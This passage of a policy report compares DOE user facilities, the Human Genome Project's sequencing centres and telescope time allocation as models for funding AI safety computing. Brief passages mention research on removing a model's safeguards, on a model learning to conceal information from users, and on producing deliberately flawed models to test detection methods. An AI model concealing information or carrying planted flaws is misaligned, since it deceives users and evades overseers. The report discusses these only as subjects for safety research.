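A beamline is a channel that carries X-rays from the ring to an experimental station with its own instruments. Beam time is the time a research team is given to use one. Beamlines leave the ring at many points, and teams on different beamlines work independently. The newest American ring, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, opened with seven beamlines, now has 29, and has room for about 30 more beyond those under construction, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Science/Basic Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. SLAC's X-ray laser has to serve its beamlines in turn, because its electrons travel in a straight line rather than around a ring.

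Suppose a university chemist wants to know why a battery electrode wears out, but her own X-ray machine is too weak to show it. She can respond to one of a light source's regular calls for proposals by describing the experiment and requesting, say, three days on a particular beamline. An independent panel judges the science, much as telescope committees do. The facility's staff separately check that the beamline can make the measurement and that the sample is safe to handle. The DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this as the usual route at its facilities, though each one manages its own reviews.

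If the facility accepts the proposal, it gives her a slot in the schedule. Her team has to register, be covered by a user agreement and appear on an approved safety form. A beamline scientist employed by the facility helps them prepare and set up the experiment. The ring usually runs around the clock, so the team works in shifts through the night. Members who do not travel can control instruments remotely, and for some simple measurements researchers post their samples and the staff do everything else. The chemist analyses the data afterwards, and the facility expects her to publish the results.

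She pays nothing for this. The DOE Office of Science has $867.7 million for its five light sources in fiscal 2026, an average of about $174 million each. Assuming a source with that average budget runs 29 beamlines for 5,000 hours a year, an hour on one beamline would cost about $1,200 and her three days about $86,000. The same sum would rent about 9,200 B300 GPU-hours at the on-demand price of $9.32 an hour.

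Companies can use the facilities too, and they pay nothing if they intend to publish. If they want to keep their results private, the department charges them the full cost, so taxpayers do not subsidise results that only the company can use. The Molecular Foundry, a DOE nanoscience centre in California, still requires a peer-reviewed proposal from companies that pay, and they must do all the research themselves. Its staff can give technical help but do not produce data for them, according to the Molecular Foundry's *User Agreements*.

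A safety funder would have to change both the publication requirement and the price for companies. Some safety research, such as a new method for removing a model's safeguards, should not be published in full. In place of a paper, the funder could accept a private report to the affected developers, followed by a public summary. Companies should pay what a commercial provider would charge. The fourteen-rack cluster costed earlier works out at about $3.65 per used GPU-hour, so charging companies only the full cost would let them buy computing at less than half the on-demand rent. Light sources don't have this problem because their hours have no market price.

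Free access also needs exceptions for urgent work. DOE Office of Science's *Office of Science Designation of a User Facility Memo* requires a laboratory seeking DOE recognition for a new user facility to disclose any time it will hold back from open competition, such as time for its director to award or its own staff to use. An AI safety facility would need such a reserve, because a proposal to test a newly released model might be out of date by the next call for proposals.

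### Who counts as a user

The department's 27 user facilities serve nearly 39,000 users a year, according to DOE Office of Science's *Science/Budget in Brief FY 2026 Congressional Justification*. They include supercomputers, neutron sources and a genome laboratory as well as accelerators. The Energy Sciences Coalition counts 28, probably because it includes the atmospheric facility, which the department assumed in its 2026 budget would close. Other agencies or industry fund the research of nearly half of the users, so access extends well beyond the department's own grant holders. Particle physics began the practice, but the three facilities run by the department's high-energy physics office had only 2,387 users, about 6% of the total.

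These totals are hard to interpret. *Defining and Counting Users for the Office of Science User Facilities* (Dehmer, 2013) set the rule that a facility counts each person once a year, however much or little they use it. Someone who visits three facilities can count three times, because facilities need not compare their lists. Dehmer, then the office's deputy director for science programs, acknowledged an "inherent desire to maximize the perceived impact" of each facility.

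Facilities also differ in whom they count as a user. Someone who only analyses the data afterwards is not a user at a light source, while people who download data are the main group of users at the atmospheric facility. The genome laboratory doesn't count the tens of thousands of scientists who use its online data, according to DOE Office of Science's *User Statistics Collection Practices, FY 2025* (2024). DOE Office of Science's *User Statistics Collection Practices, FY 2026* (2025) defines supercomputer users as everyone with an active account under a valid agreement. A safety cluster that adopted this definition would count a student who ran one test job the same as a group that used a million GPU-hours. Its funder would learn more from each project's GPU-hours.

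### The collaboration model

Physicists at the LHC share the same data, whereas each team at a light source collects its own data to answer its own question. The collider's two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, each belong to a collaboration of about 3,000 scientists from well over a hundred institutes. The institutes built different parts of the detector, share its running costs, and send people to take shifts operating it and checking the data. In return, their members can analyse everything the detector records, and the collaboration checks each analysis before publishing it. Papers usually list the whole collaboration in alphabetical order, so an outsider can't tell from a paper who had the idea.

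Physicists organise this way because one small group could not build or operate such a detector. They also have to agree on what to record, since collisions happen too quickly for the detector to store them all. Smaller collaborations work much the same way. At Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, groups from several universities and laboratories usually submit a proposal together, and a single proposal may involve several hundred people, according to the DOE Office of Science.

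AI safety researchers could use this arrangement for a large training experiment. Suppose several groups want to know when a model first learns to conceal information from its users. They could train one model together, save copies throughout training, and let every group examine them. One group might prepare the training text, another run the computers, and others design the tests. Before starting, they would have to agree on the text and on how often to save copies, because changing either later could mean paying for the whole run again.

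Most safety experiments are too small to justify as much coordination as the LHC collaborations need. Safety research groups also disagree about which dangers matter, and a researcher looking for a first job may gain little from being one of hundreds of authors on a paper. The LHC collaborations could agree on an instrument suited to many questions. A shared training run would need a similarly broad purpose, or most of the groups would do better with their own smaller models.

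### When sharing pays

Sharing a machine makes most sense when it can't be split into smaller ones, researchers can't get the same thing elsewhere, and running it takes specialists. An X-ray ring meets all three conditions. A ring with a single beamline would still need most of the accelerator, so building separate rings for 29 teams would cost far more than sharing one. No company sells X-rays of comparable quality, and a chemist could not operate the ring herself.

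GPUs meet these conditions to very different degrees, depending on how many a researcher needs and for what:

| Equipment | Can it be divided? | Can researchers get it elsewhere? | Does it need specialists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray ring | No, but many teams can use it at once | No | Yes |
| A few GPUs | Yes | Yes, by the hour | The provider supplies most of them |
| Thousands of linked GPUs | Not if one experiment needs them all | Mostly on long contracts | Yes |
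| A very large model open to inspection | No, the whole model must stay in memory | Rarely | Yes |

The case for a shared facility is weakest for ordinary GPUs. The department's definition of a user facility requires that it not compete with an available private service, and private companies clearly rent out GPUs in small numbers. The 2026 shortage complicates this, because a sold-out service isn't really available. But a funder can deal with a shortage by reserving GPUs in advance, without building a facility or reviewing proposals.

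The department's supercomputers show how this boundary can move. Official descriptions issued with Dehmer's rules in 2013 said that research on the largest ones "would not be feasible on commercially available machines". The DOE Office of Science left that sentence out of its 2024 edition. The change may be purely editorial, but cloud companies now rent out clusters far larger than any in 2013. The department also requires that much of the time on these machines go to jobs that need more than a fifth of the whole computer, which smaller machines can't run.

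Large linked clusters can be rented too, but often only for much longer than a researcher needs them. At the reserved price of $5.02 per GPU-hour, 3,000 B300s cost about $11 million for a month and $132 million for a year. If the provider insists on a year, a group with a one-month experiment has to pay for eleven months it can't use. A facility could sign the contract and give twelve groups a month each. The groups would be sharing the contract more than the machine, and this works only if the funder can find twelve good experiments of that size each year.

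Very large models are more like an X-ray ring, because many researchers can share one. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, so asking it even one question requires about eight B300 GPUs. At the reserved price, these cost about $350,000 a year. One researcher would leave them idle most of the time, but twenty could share them for about $17,500 each, because the same copy can answer many requests at once. Companies already sell shared access to people who only want the model's answers. Interpretability researchers also need to record and change the signals inside the model, which commercial services rarely allow. Hosted-model services for safety research try to provide this access, but they can do so only for models whose developers release the parameters or agree to host them.

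### A facility or vouchers

A funder could give researchers vouchers instead of running a facility. Researchers could spend these compute credits with any approved provider, choose the hardware that suits their experiment, and start as soon as they found a machine. The funder would not need to predict which GPUs will be useful in four years, and could end the scheme when the last vouchers expired. Vouchers also suit small and irregular needs, for which writing a proposal to a facility would take more of a researcher's time than the computing is worth.

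At present, vouchers buy less computing time than a dedicated cluster for the same money. The fourteen-rack cluster costs about $26 million a year, including storage and staff, and delivers about 7.1 million used GPU-hours if people use it 80% of the time. The same yearly sum in vouchers would buy about 2.8 million hours at the on-demand price. If the funder instead reserved GPUs in bulk and shared them out, it would get about 4.1 million used hours at the same utilisation, without tying up $91 million in equipment. But if GPU prices fell, vouchers would buy more hours every year while the cluster's costs stayed much the same.

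A voucher also comes with less help than beam time does. The beamline scientist knows the instrument and can often spot a mistake before it ruins the experiment. A cloud company's support staff will fix a broken machine, but they are unlikely to notice that a safety test is measuring the wrong thing. The funder could let researchers spend part of a voucher on an experienced engineer, but it would then have to find enough engineers willing to do short jobs for many groups.

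Vouchers are probably better for providing ordinary GPUs, and a facility is probably better for hosting large models that researchers need to inspect. It is unclear which is better for large linked clusters. A funder could test demand for these clusters by letting voucher holders pool their credits to book a large block. If groups repeatedly tried to book one and no provider would sell them a short enough contract, the funder would have good evidence that a facility could offer something researchers can't buy.

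## Genome sequencing centres and production at falling cost

Vouchers and user facilities both leave researchers to run their own experiments. Between 1990 and 2003, the funders of the Human Genome Project instead paid production centres to determine the order of the three billion chemical letters, called bases, in human DNA. Biologists who wanted to study a gene could download its sequence without applying for time on a machine.

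### From pilot projects to a few large centres

The sequencing machines of the 1990s could read only several hundred bases at a time, so a centre broke DNA into overlapping fragments, read each stretch several times, and joined the pieces with software. Staff repeated these steps millions of times, which made the work more like manufacturing than a series of experiments. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, reports that the planners budgeted $3 billion, about $1 per finished base, and allowed at most one error in 10,000 bases.

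The US government began with pilot projects. In 1996 the agency that is now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) chose six American centres and budgeted $18 million for the first year and $60 million over three years, according to BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996). It expected them to sequence about 3% of human DNA in two years, and planned to judge them at that point on the amount, cost and accuracy of the sequence they had produced.

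By the end of the pilot phase in March 1999, eight teams, some with money from DOE or from abroad, had finished 260 million bases, about 9% of the genome, and had cut the cost to between 20 and 30 cents per base, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*. For the first large grants, reviewers considered only pilots that had finished at least 15 million bases, and NHGRI gave three academic groups $81.6 million. The Wellcome Trust, a British foundation, made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre, near Cambridge, for the next year. These four groups and a DOE laboratory were the five largest centres. They met weekly and shared materials and methods.

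NHGRI increasingly concentrated its funding for sequencing centres in three of them. Those three received about half of the money in 1996 and, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 87% in 2000, when NHGRI still supported twelve centres. From 2008 to 2015, they were the only centres it funded.

Sequencing probably sped up for other reasons besides the concentration of money. Russo, in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, calls the 10% that centres had completed by 1998 disappointing. He reports two explanations for the later acceleration from Robert Waterston, who ran the centre at Washington University in St. Louis. The centres had bought better machines, and a new company, Celera, had announced that it would sequence the genome itself.

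### Comparing centres and paying for better machines

*Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* points out that few sciences can measure progress as easily as sequencing, where funders can count bases per week. But the count can mislead, because a centre can lower its cost per base by accepting more errors. The centres therefore agreed to exchange raw data, which two other centres would reassemble and compare with the published sequence. NHGRI later offered $2.8 million a year, less than 2% of its sequencing spending in 2000, for a separate centre to check the producers' work.

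Centres also had to say in advance which regions they would sequence, so that two of them would not do the same work. A centre could gain by claiming more than it could finish, so from 1997 the participants limited each centre's claims to about three times the sequence it had released the year before. A funder of computing could similarly base a group's next allocation partly on what it did with the last one.

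It also helped that NHGRI funded the centres through cooperative agreements, which allowed its staff to coordinate the centres and revise plans along the way. Under an ordinary research grant, staff would have had little influence once the work began. A contract would have required them to specify the product at the start, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that sequencing technology was changing too fast for that. NHGRI also collected detailed costs from every centre, including labour, chemicals, overheads and machines written off over three years, as listed in its *Cost Categories*.

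Sequencing cost about $10 per base at the start of the project, according to *The emergence and diffusion of DNA microarray technology*. The planners knew they could not finish on time with existing methods, so they encouraged companies and universities to develop better ones. NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program* continued this effort after the project ended. NHGRI invited the first proposals in 2004 and was still making grants in 2014, when it awarded $14.5 million. Even if the recipients had spent all of that in one year, it would have been less than a fifth of what the three production centres received. Nobody can say how much these grants lowered the cost of sequencing, because companies were already developing some of the new machines before the programme began.

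### Releasing data within a day

In February 1996 about fifty scientists and administrators met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing. American policy at the time let researchers withhold their data for six months. Waterston and John Sulston, who led the Sanger Centre, proposed that large centres automatically release every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases, preferably daily, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to the two men's earlier work on a nematode worm. Sharing unfinished data had helped laboratories studying the worm find errors and avoid duplicating each other's work.

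Daily release also made it harder to patent genes whose function nobody knew, because a published sequence was no longer new. Several people at the meeting worried that companies would otherwise patent large parts of the genome.

Some scientists objected strongly to daily release. Maynard Olson of the University of Washington, who supported open data, boycotted the meeting because he thought a laboratory needed more than a day to find out whether its machine was working. Craig Venter, who later founded Celera, argued for caution in releasing unreviewed data. Supporters replied that centres would mark the daily releases as preliminary and check the finished sequence separately. This answered much of the objection, though a careless user could still build on an early error.

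Many centres released data more slowly than the rules required. In 1997 some released it only once a quarter because of technical problems. The participants' vote in Bermuda was not legally binding, but the Wellcome Trust and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, made rapid release a condition of their grants. In April 1997 NHGRI set a 24-hour limit for releasing stretches of at least 2,000 bases.

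### Genes first sequenced by Celera

Celera sold access to its data. In 2001 it published an incomplete draft of the genome, which academics could use for free in non-commercial research but could not pass on. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the full database, and any company needed a licence to sell a product based on the data. The restriction on each gene ended once the public project had also sequenced it, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes.

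Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this episode to measure how restrictions on data affect later research. She compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced with 2,851 other genes first sequenced in 2001. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene and 2.1 per gene in the other group. Laboratories used 3.0% of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4% of the others.

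The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in papers fell from 40% to 15% of the average for all genes, and the gap in diagnostic tests fell from 38% to 23%. She also followed individual genes over time and found that publications about a gene increased once it became public.

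Williams's most convincing test used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict its release year. Scientists soon published on both groups at similar rates, but in 2009 they still knew less about the traits and diseases linked to the genes released in 2003. Williams puts the overall loss of research and products at 20% to 30%, but this is a loose summary, because her estimates for papers alone range from 12% to 45% depending on the method.

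She couldn't tell how much of this research was lost and how much moved to other genes. Her comparison also leaves out the possibility that Celera's entry led the public project to finish sooner. Sampat and Williams (2015), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, later found that gene patents had no important effect on subsequent research on average, so ownership does not always discourage it. Celera's terms may have done more harm because they restricted sharing of the data itself. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether she could show the data to her own graduate students. AI developers could easily cause the same confusion if they negotiate a separate contract with each safety researcher who uses a model. A funder could offer a short standard licence that specifies who may use the model and what they may publish.

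### What cheap sequencing did to the centres

Wetterstrand and LoTempio give NHGRI's estimates of the cost of sequencing one human genome:

| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 |
| October 2008 | $342,502 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 |
| October 2014 | $5,731 |
| May 2022 (latest in the series) | $562 |

The cost of sequencing a genome halved about every 20 months until late 2007. The centres then began using machines that read huge numbers of fragments at once, and for four years the cost halved about every five months. From 2011 to 2022, each halving took nearly three years. These figures cover only production, and as the machines changed, NHGRI changed its assumptions about how many times a centre must read a genome. In September 2022 the manufacturer Illumina said its new machines would reduce the cost to $200 (Genetic Literacy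 Project, *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code*, 2022). That was a company's forecast for its own product and is not comparable with NHGRI's estimates.

NHGRI's sequencing budget fell from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, not adjusted for inflation. The 2002 budget would have paid for about three genomes at that September's price, and the 2020 budget would have paid for at most 83,000 at that year's average price. The budget started to fall when the Human Genome Project ended, several years before the new machines arrived, so cheap sequencing can't explain all of the decline.

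Cheap sequencing took away the centres' main advantage, because a university department could now buy a sequencer or send its samples to a company. The centres kept the work that still benefited from their size, such as studies of common diseases that require very large numbers of samples to be processed in the same way. A safety production centre could similarly lose its advantage if computing became cheaper or research agents could do its work. A funder could prepare for this by renting the centre's equipment and reviewing every two or three years whether other groups can make its product themselves.

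### Buying early or waiting

When unit costs are falling, a funder gets more for its money by waiting, but researchers get the results later. Suppose a funder had $30 million to spend on sequencing human genomes. NHGRI's prices show how many it would have bought under three plans, starting in either 2008 or 2012:

| Plan | Starting April 2008 | Starting April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Spend everything at once | 22 | 5,100 |
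| Spend $10 million each April for three years | 389 | 5,200 |
| Wait two years, then spend everything | 952 | 6,100 |

A funder that waited two years from 2008 could have bought 43 times as many genomes with the same money, but one that waited two years from 2012 could have bought only 20% more. Nobody could have been sure in advance that the rapid fall in prices was over. Spending in stages is a reasonable compromise because it yields some results immediately and lets the funder change plans if prices move.

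Waiting to sequence a genome is worthwhile if the price falls by a larger proportion than the value of the results. Between April 2008 and April 2010 the price fell by 98%, so waiting was better unless the delay made the results almost worthless. Between April 2012 and April 2014 it fell by 17%, so buying at once was better if waiting would have reduced the value of the results by more than that.

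Safety research probably loses value faster than a genome does, because developers keep replacing the models it studies. If a study of a current model is worth half as much a year later, a funder should wait only if it expects the price of computing to halve by then. GPU rents rose in 2026, so waiting would have been a mistake, because the research would have cost more and been worth less. The rule applies to finished research and does not justify buying machines before researchers have a use for them.

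Genome funders also had reason to buy early because producers' costs tend to fall with practice, and large early orders gave manufacturers a reason to develop better machines. A safety funder's orders are too small to affect the price of GPUs. Its closest equivalent to NHGRI's technology grants would be to fund research methods that need less computing, such as a way to detect a hidden flaw with a tenth as much.

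### What a safety centre could produce

Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, are an obvious candidate. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text. Suppose a B300 GPU performs 10^15 useful calculations a second and costs $5.02 an hour, the reserved price. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on two trillion tokens would take about 233,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.2 million. Storing 150 checkpoints would take 21 terabytes.

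Twenty groups that each trained such a model would spend $23 million between them. Most would not train one at that price, so central production would mainly allow experiments that they cannot currently afford. The centre could publish each checkpoint as soon as it was saved, as the Bermuda rules required for DNA. Outsiders might then notice a fault before the centre had paid for the rest of the run.

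Deliberately flawed models, which researchers use to test detection methods, are much cheaper to make. On the same assumptions, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would cost about $60. The centre could afford hundreds of failed attempts, and it would spend nearly all its money on people to design the flaws and check that they work. It should release these models quickly but keep the flaws secret until researchers have submitted their answers.

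Interpretability data is less suitable for central production than it looks. Recording the output of one layer over a billion tokens produces 16 terabytes of signals, but it takes only about 40 GPU-hours and costs about $200. Many researchers would find it easier to record the signals again than to download them. A centre would do better to distribute the trained networks that break the signals into parts, because training them takes more computing and skill than recording the signals.

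The Human Genome Project could buy sequence in bulk because everyone had agreed what a good sequence was and when the work would be finished. Safety products have this to different degrees:

| Product | What a funder can check | When it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | Errors per 10,000 bases and remaining gaps | When the sequence is complete |
| Checkpoints | Whether the centre followed the published training plan | When training ends |
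| Flawed test models | How often the flaw appears when it should and when it should not | When the set reaches an agreed size |
| Interpretability networks | How accurately the parts reproduce the original signals | No agreed point |

Checkpoints are the most similar to the genome, but they become less useful as developers change how they train models, whereas a human sequence from 2003 still describes human DNA. A funder can verify that a flawed model contains the planted flaw, but not that the flaw resembles one that would arise by accident, so a detection method might find every planted flaw and miss the accidental ones. Interpretability networks are even harder to specify, because a network can accurately reproduce a model's internal signals using parts that have little to do with how the model reaches its answers.

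A funder could copy the pilot phase before paying for a centre. It could ask five or six groups to make flawed models to the same specification, have each group test the others' models, and compare the models' costs. It would then give large grants to the groups whose models passed. If the groups could not agree on what a good flawed model was, the funder would learn this after paying only for some salaries and a few thousand GPU-hours.

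## How telescope time is awarded

NHGRI could compare sequencing centres by their costs and error rates, but astronomers who award telescope time have to compare proposals as different as observing Neptune and finding the first galaxies, before either team has collected any data. Large observatories mostly leave the choice to committees of astronomers. No competition for telescope time has attracted more proposals than the one for the James Webb Space Telescope.

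### One year of the Webb competition

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs the James Webb Space Telescope and awards its time in yearly cycles. It invited proposals for Cycle 5 on 1 August 2025, with a deadline of 15 October. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) reports 2,568 valid proposals for new observations, totaling 99,782 hours when about 8,000 were available. STScI accepted about 9% of the proposals.

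The number of hours a team requests determines who reviews its proposal:

| Size | Hours requested | Reviewed by | Accepted | Proposals per acceptance | Hours awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Up to 20 | Outside reviewers who never meet | 105 | 9.6 | 1,116 |
| Small | Over 20, up to 50 | A panel that meets online | 70 | 14.2 | 2,409 |
| Medium | Over 50, up to 130 | A panel that meets online | 40 | 11.3 | 3,054 |
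| Large | Over 130 | An executive committee that meets in person | 10 | 11.1 | 1,430 |

Applicants must leave out anything that would identify them, because STScI wants reviewers to judge the science rather than the people. They can't claim earlier work as their own, or even say anonymously that the team is well qualified. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) lists 75 disqualified proposals, 22 of them for breaking anonymity and 26 for changing the font, margins or template.

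The committee had 550 members in Cycle 5. Of these, 322 were outside reviewers who graded the very small proposals at home, and STScI ranked those proposals by their grades. Members of the online panels also graded proposals individually at first, but then spent four days discussing and regrading roughly the top third. Two executive committees, one for our galaxy and one for everything beyond it, handled the large proposals in the same way. Each panel's allowance of hours was proportional to the hours its applicants had requested. This is a simple way to divide time between subjects, but it gives astronomers in every subject a reason to request more.

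The committee makes recommendations to STScI's director, who made the final decision in March 2026. Staff then checked whether the telescope could make each observation as planned. The director can also award discretionary time outside the competition, usually for urgent observations that nobody could have proposed in October.

Some urgent observations go through the ordinary competition. In a "target of opportunity" proposal, a team asks for time on Webb to observe an event that may never happen. STScI accepted seven of 94 such proposals in Cycle 5, including plans for observing a collision with Jupiter or Saturn and for observing an asteroid that threatens the Earth.

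A successful team may have sole use of its data for up to a year, after which anyone can download them and write papers the original team never planned. STScI will publish the data from 28% of the Cycle 5 hours at once, including data from the programmes that the executive committees chose.

### What it costs to compete

*How to access astronomical observation facilities?* (De Becker, 2026) describes writing a proposal as demanding work for which junior researchers are often poorly prepared. Nobody publishes the hours it takes, so the figures here are rough estimates. The average Cycle 5 proposal had a leader and twelve other investigators. If the leader spent a 40-hour week on it and the others spent two hours each, the total was 64 hours per proposal. At that rate, the 2,568 proposals took about 164,000 hours to write, or about 21 hours for every telescope hour awarded. If the true figure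 per proposal is half or double this, the ratio is 10 or 41. Reviewing took much less time, between three and four hours per telescope hour even if each of the 550 members spent 50 hours on it.

Writing proposals costs little compared with the telescope itself. If Webb's $10 billion lifetime cost buys twenty years of observing at 8,000 hours a year, an hour costs about $62,500. At $100 for an hour of an astronomer's time, the writing adds about $2,000 to each hour of observing, or 3%. Some of that effort would have gone into planning the research anyway, and a rejected team can try again the next year.

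The same competition would be a wasteful way to award GPU time. An allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours on the fourteen-rack cluster costs the funder about $180,000. If eleven teams each spent 64 hours competing for it, they would use about $70,000 of researchers' time, nearly 40% of the allocation's value. Limiting each proposal to one day's work would cut this to about 5%. A safety funder should therefore keep its forms short, or buy enough computing that most good proposals succeed.

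### Anonymous proposals

STScI first made proposals fully anonymous to reviewers in 2018, for the Hubble Space Telescope. For years before, proposals led by men had succeeded slightly more often than those led by women. In the first anonymous round, women succeeded 8.7% of the time and men 8.0%, a reversal that astronomers often cite. STScI accepted only 40 proposals in that round, about twelve of them led by women, and the two rates would have been equal if it had accepted one fewer of those twelve. The long record before 2018 is much stronger evidence of a gap than this one round is of anonymity closing it.

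ALMA, the array of radio dishes in Chile, has a larger record. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, analysed more than 20,000 proposals from 2011 to 2025. While reviewers could see names, astronomers who had applied in every round ranked well above average. Their advantage shrank considerably after ALMA stopped identifying the team leader in 2019 and hid the whole team's names from 2021. First-time applicants still ranked below average, possibly because they have less practice and write weaker proposals, so anonymity probably removed only the advantage of a known name. Carpenter and Corvillón found no significant difference between the rankings of men and women under either system.

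Webb proposals have been anonymous from the start, but Christopher Williams, a management scholar, has looked for bias in the results. *An update to 'Allocating time on scientific platforms in outer space'* (2026) uses regression to relate the hours each team received to its characteristics. It covers 1,208 programmes from five cycles, while his earlier study covered 723 from the first three. A programme whose data became public at once received about twice as many hours as a comparable one with a period of exclusive use, and each additional team member was associated with about 2% more hours. The leader's sex made no difference overall. American leaders received about 14% more hours than others, and leaders with an earlier Webb programme about 19% more. Neither difference was significant in the first study.

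These numbers are weak evidence about fairness, because Williams studied only accepted programmes. A team that wins 150 hours usually asked for about 150 hours, so the regression mostly shows who runs big projects. Big projects need many people, and STScI commonly releases their data immediately. A better test of bias would compare acceptance rates. In Cycle 5, STScI accepted 9.3% of proposals with American leaders and 8.3% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

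Williams offers two possible explanations for the effect of experience. Applicants may cite earlier programmes by number, which might let a reviewer guess who they are. A more innocent explanation is that success teaches people to plan larger projects. Still, 46% of the leaders accepted in Cycle 5 had never led a Webb programme.

### Applicants as reviewers

Anonymity does not reduce the reviewers' workload. In 2009 the astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari suggested requiring everyone who applies for telescope time to review a few of the other proposals, so that the supply of reviewers would grow with the number of applications. To discourage careless or spiteful reviews, they suggested a small bonus for applicants whose rankings came close to the consensus. But this bonus would give reviewers a reason to rank an unusual idea as they expect others to, rather than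 by their own judgment.

Wolfgang Kerzendorf, Ferdinando Patat and colleagues tested a version of this at the European Southern Observatory (ESO) in 2018. The applicants behind about 170 proposals volunteered to review eight others each, while the usual panels judged the same proposals separately. Statistically, the volunteers' rankings differed from the panels' no more than two panels' rankings would differ from each other. But the volunteers' rankings didn't affect who got telescope time, so nobody had a reason to mark down a rival.

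ALMA adopted the method to award telescope time. By 2019 it needed 158 panel members, three times as many as when it opened, and a typical member read about 100 proposals. Since 2021 each team has had to nominate a reviewer, who ranks ten proposals from best to worst. If the reviewer doesn't, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. About 1,100 people, including students, now review proposals each year without holding meetings.

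Carpenter and Corvillón found that the rankings followed much the same pattern by region, instrument and subject as before, and that the top 15% of proposals covered as many subjects. East Asian applicants did better under the new system, but the improvement began a year after the change and nobody has explained it. ALMA introduced full anonymity at the same time and was also encouraging astronomers to ask for longer observations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new system.

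ALMA's reviewers rated a sample of one another's comments without seeing who wrote them. They rated 54% high quality, 36% adequate and 10% low quality, and students' reviews scored about as well as senior astronomers'. Only a fifth of reviewers took part, and they were keener than average, but the result counters the objection that students would write worse reviews.

After ranking the proposals, ALMA's reviewers may read one another's comments and change their rankings. One of ALMA's advisory committees has repeatedly asked to make this step compulsory, and another opposes the idea (ALMA, 2026). The decision probably matters less than the disagreement suggests, because reviewers changed only 6.5% of their rankings when they had the chance.

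Webb's review process is changing in a similar way. In Cycle 6, most small proposals go to outside reviewers rather than panels that meet, and anyone who applied may have to review in Cycle 7, according to STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates*. The telescope's users' committee has also made recommendations on a partly distributed review system, according to STScI's *The Report from the 20th JSTUC Meeting Is Now Available* (2026).

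### How far reviewers agree

Patat had earlier studied ESO's ordinary panels, using about 15,000 proposals and 140,000 grades from more than 500 reviewers over eight years. When one reviewer put a proposal in the top quarter, another reviewer on the same panel did so only about a third of the time, compared with a quarter if both had graded at random. From these grades, Patat estimated that two separate panels of six would have about 55% of their top-quarter proposals in common.

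Reviewers at ALMA disagree just as often. For 26% of proposals, one reviewer ranked the proposal first out of ten and another ranked it last. When two reviewers had read the same pair of proposals, they agreed on which was better 56% to 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Members of the old panels agreed no more often before they met. After discussion, they agreed on 63% to 71% of pairs, but discussion is bound to increase agreement, so this doesn't show that a different panel would have reached the same conclusion.

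These figures allow a rough estimate of how much depends on which reviewers a proposal happens to get. Suppose reviewers' opinions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If two of them agree on a fraction *a* of pairs, the correlation between their opinions is

r = sin(π(a − ½))

With a = 0.565, r is 0.20. The average opinion of n reviewers then has a correlation with the average of another n of

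n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

For ten reviewers this gives a correlation of 0.71. If ten reviewers chose the best 10% of proposals and ten others repeated the exercise, about half of the winners would then be the same. The method is crude, but its results are also close to both of Patat's figures for ESO. AI researchers saw similar disagreement in 2014, when the conference now called NeurIPS gave 166 papers to two separate committees. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

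Random selection would reproduce only a tenth of the winners, so reproducing half means that ten mediocre judges are together quite informative. But an astronomer whose Webb proposal is rejected can't conclude much about her idea, and Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz acknowledge that STScI turned away many excellent proposals that reviewers liked.

### Drawing lots

If the last few places depend largely on luck, a funder could save effort by awarding them by lot. Under a partial lottery, reviewers accept the outstanding proposals, reject the poor ones, and draw at random among the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation does this with applications near the funding line that its panels can't rank against each other. Supporters also argue that unusual ideas, which divide reviewers, have a better chance in a draw than when reviewers' grades are averaged.

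The strongest economic argument for a partial lottery is that applicants have less reason to keep polishing a proposal once it is good enough to enter the draw. The biologists Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom modelled grant competitions in 2019 and found that when few applicants can win, the value of the time they spend trying to outdo each other can nearly equal the value of the research.

But a lottery among too many proposals disregards what the reviewers know. By the estimate above, ten reviewers' average opinion is a fair guide to what ten more would think, so a funder that chose at random from the top half would often pass over proposals most astronomers prefer. A lottery also rewards submitting many proposals. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz tell applicants that Webb's selection "is not a lottery" in which more proposals mean better odds, and mention that the people who submitted the most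 in Cycle 5 won nothing.

For AI safety, a small random draw among projects near the cut-off would also create two similar groups, one with computing and one without, and the funder could compare what they achieved a year later. The comparison would give better evidence than exists now on whether safety researchers are short of computing power. A draw should include only projects the funder is willing to see go ahead, so reviewers would have to remove dangerous experiments first.

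### Proposals written with AI

Requests for Webb time have risen quickly:

| Cycle | Deadline | Proposals | Hours requested | Hours requested per hour offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | October 2024 | 2,377 | 78,000 | 9 |
| 5 | October 2025 | 2,935 | 101,751 | 13 |
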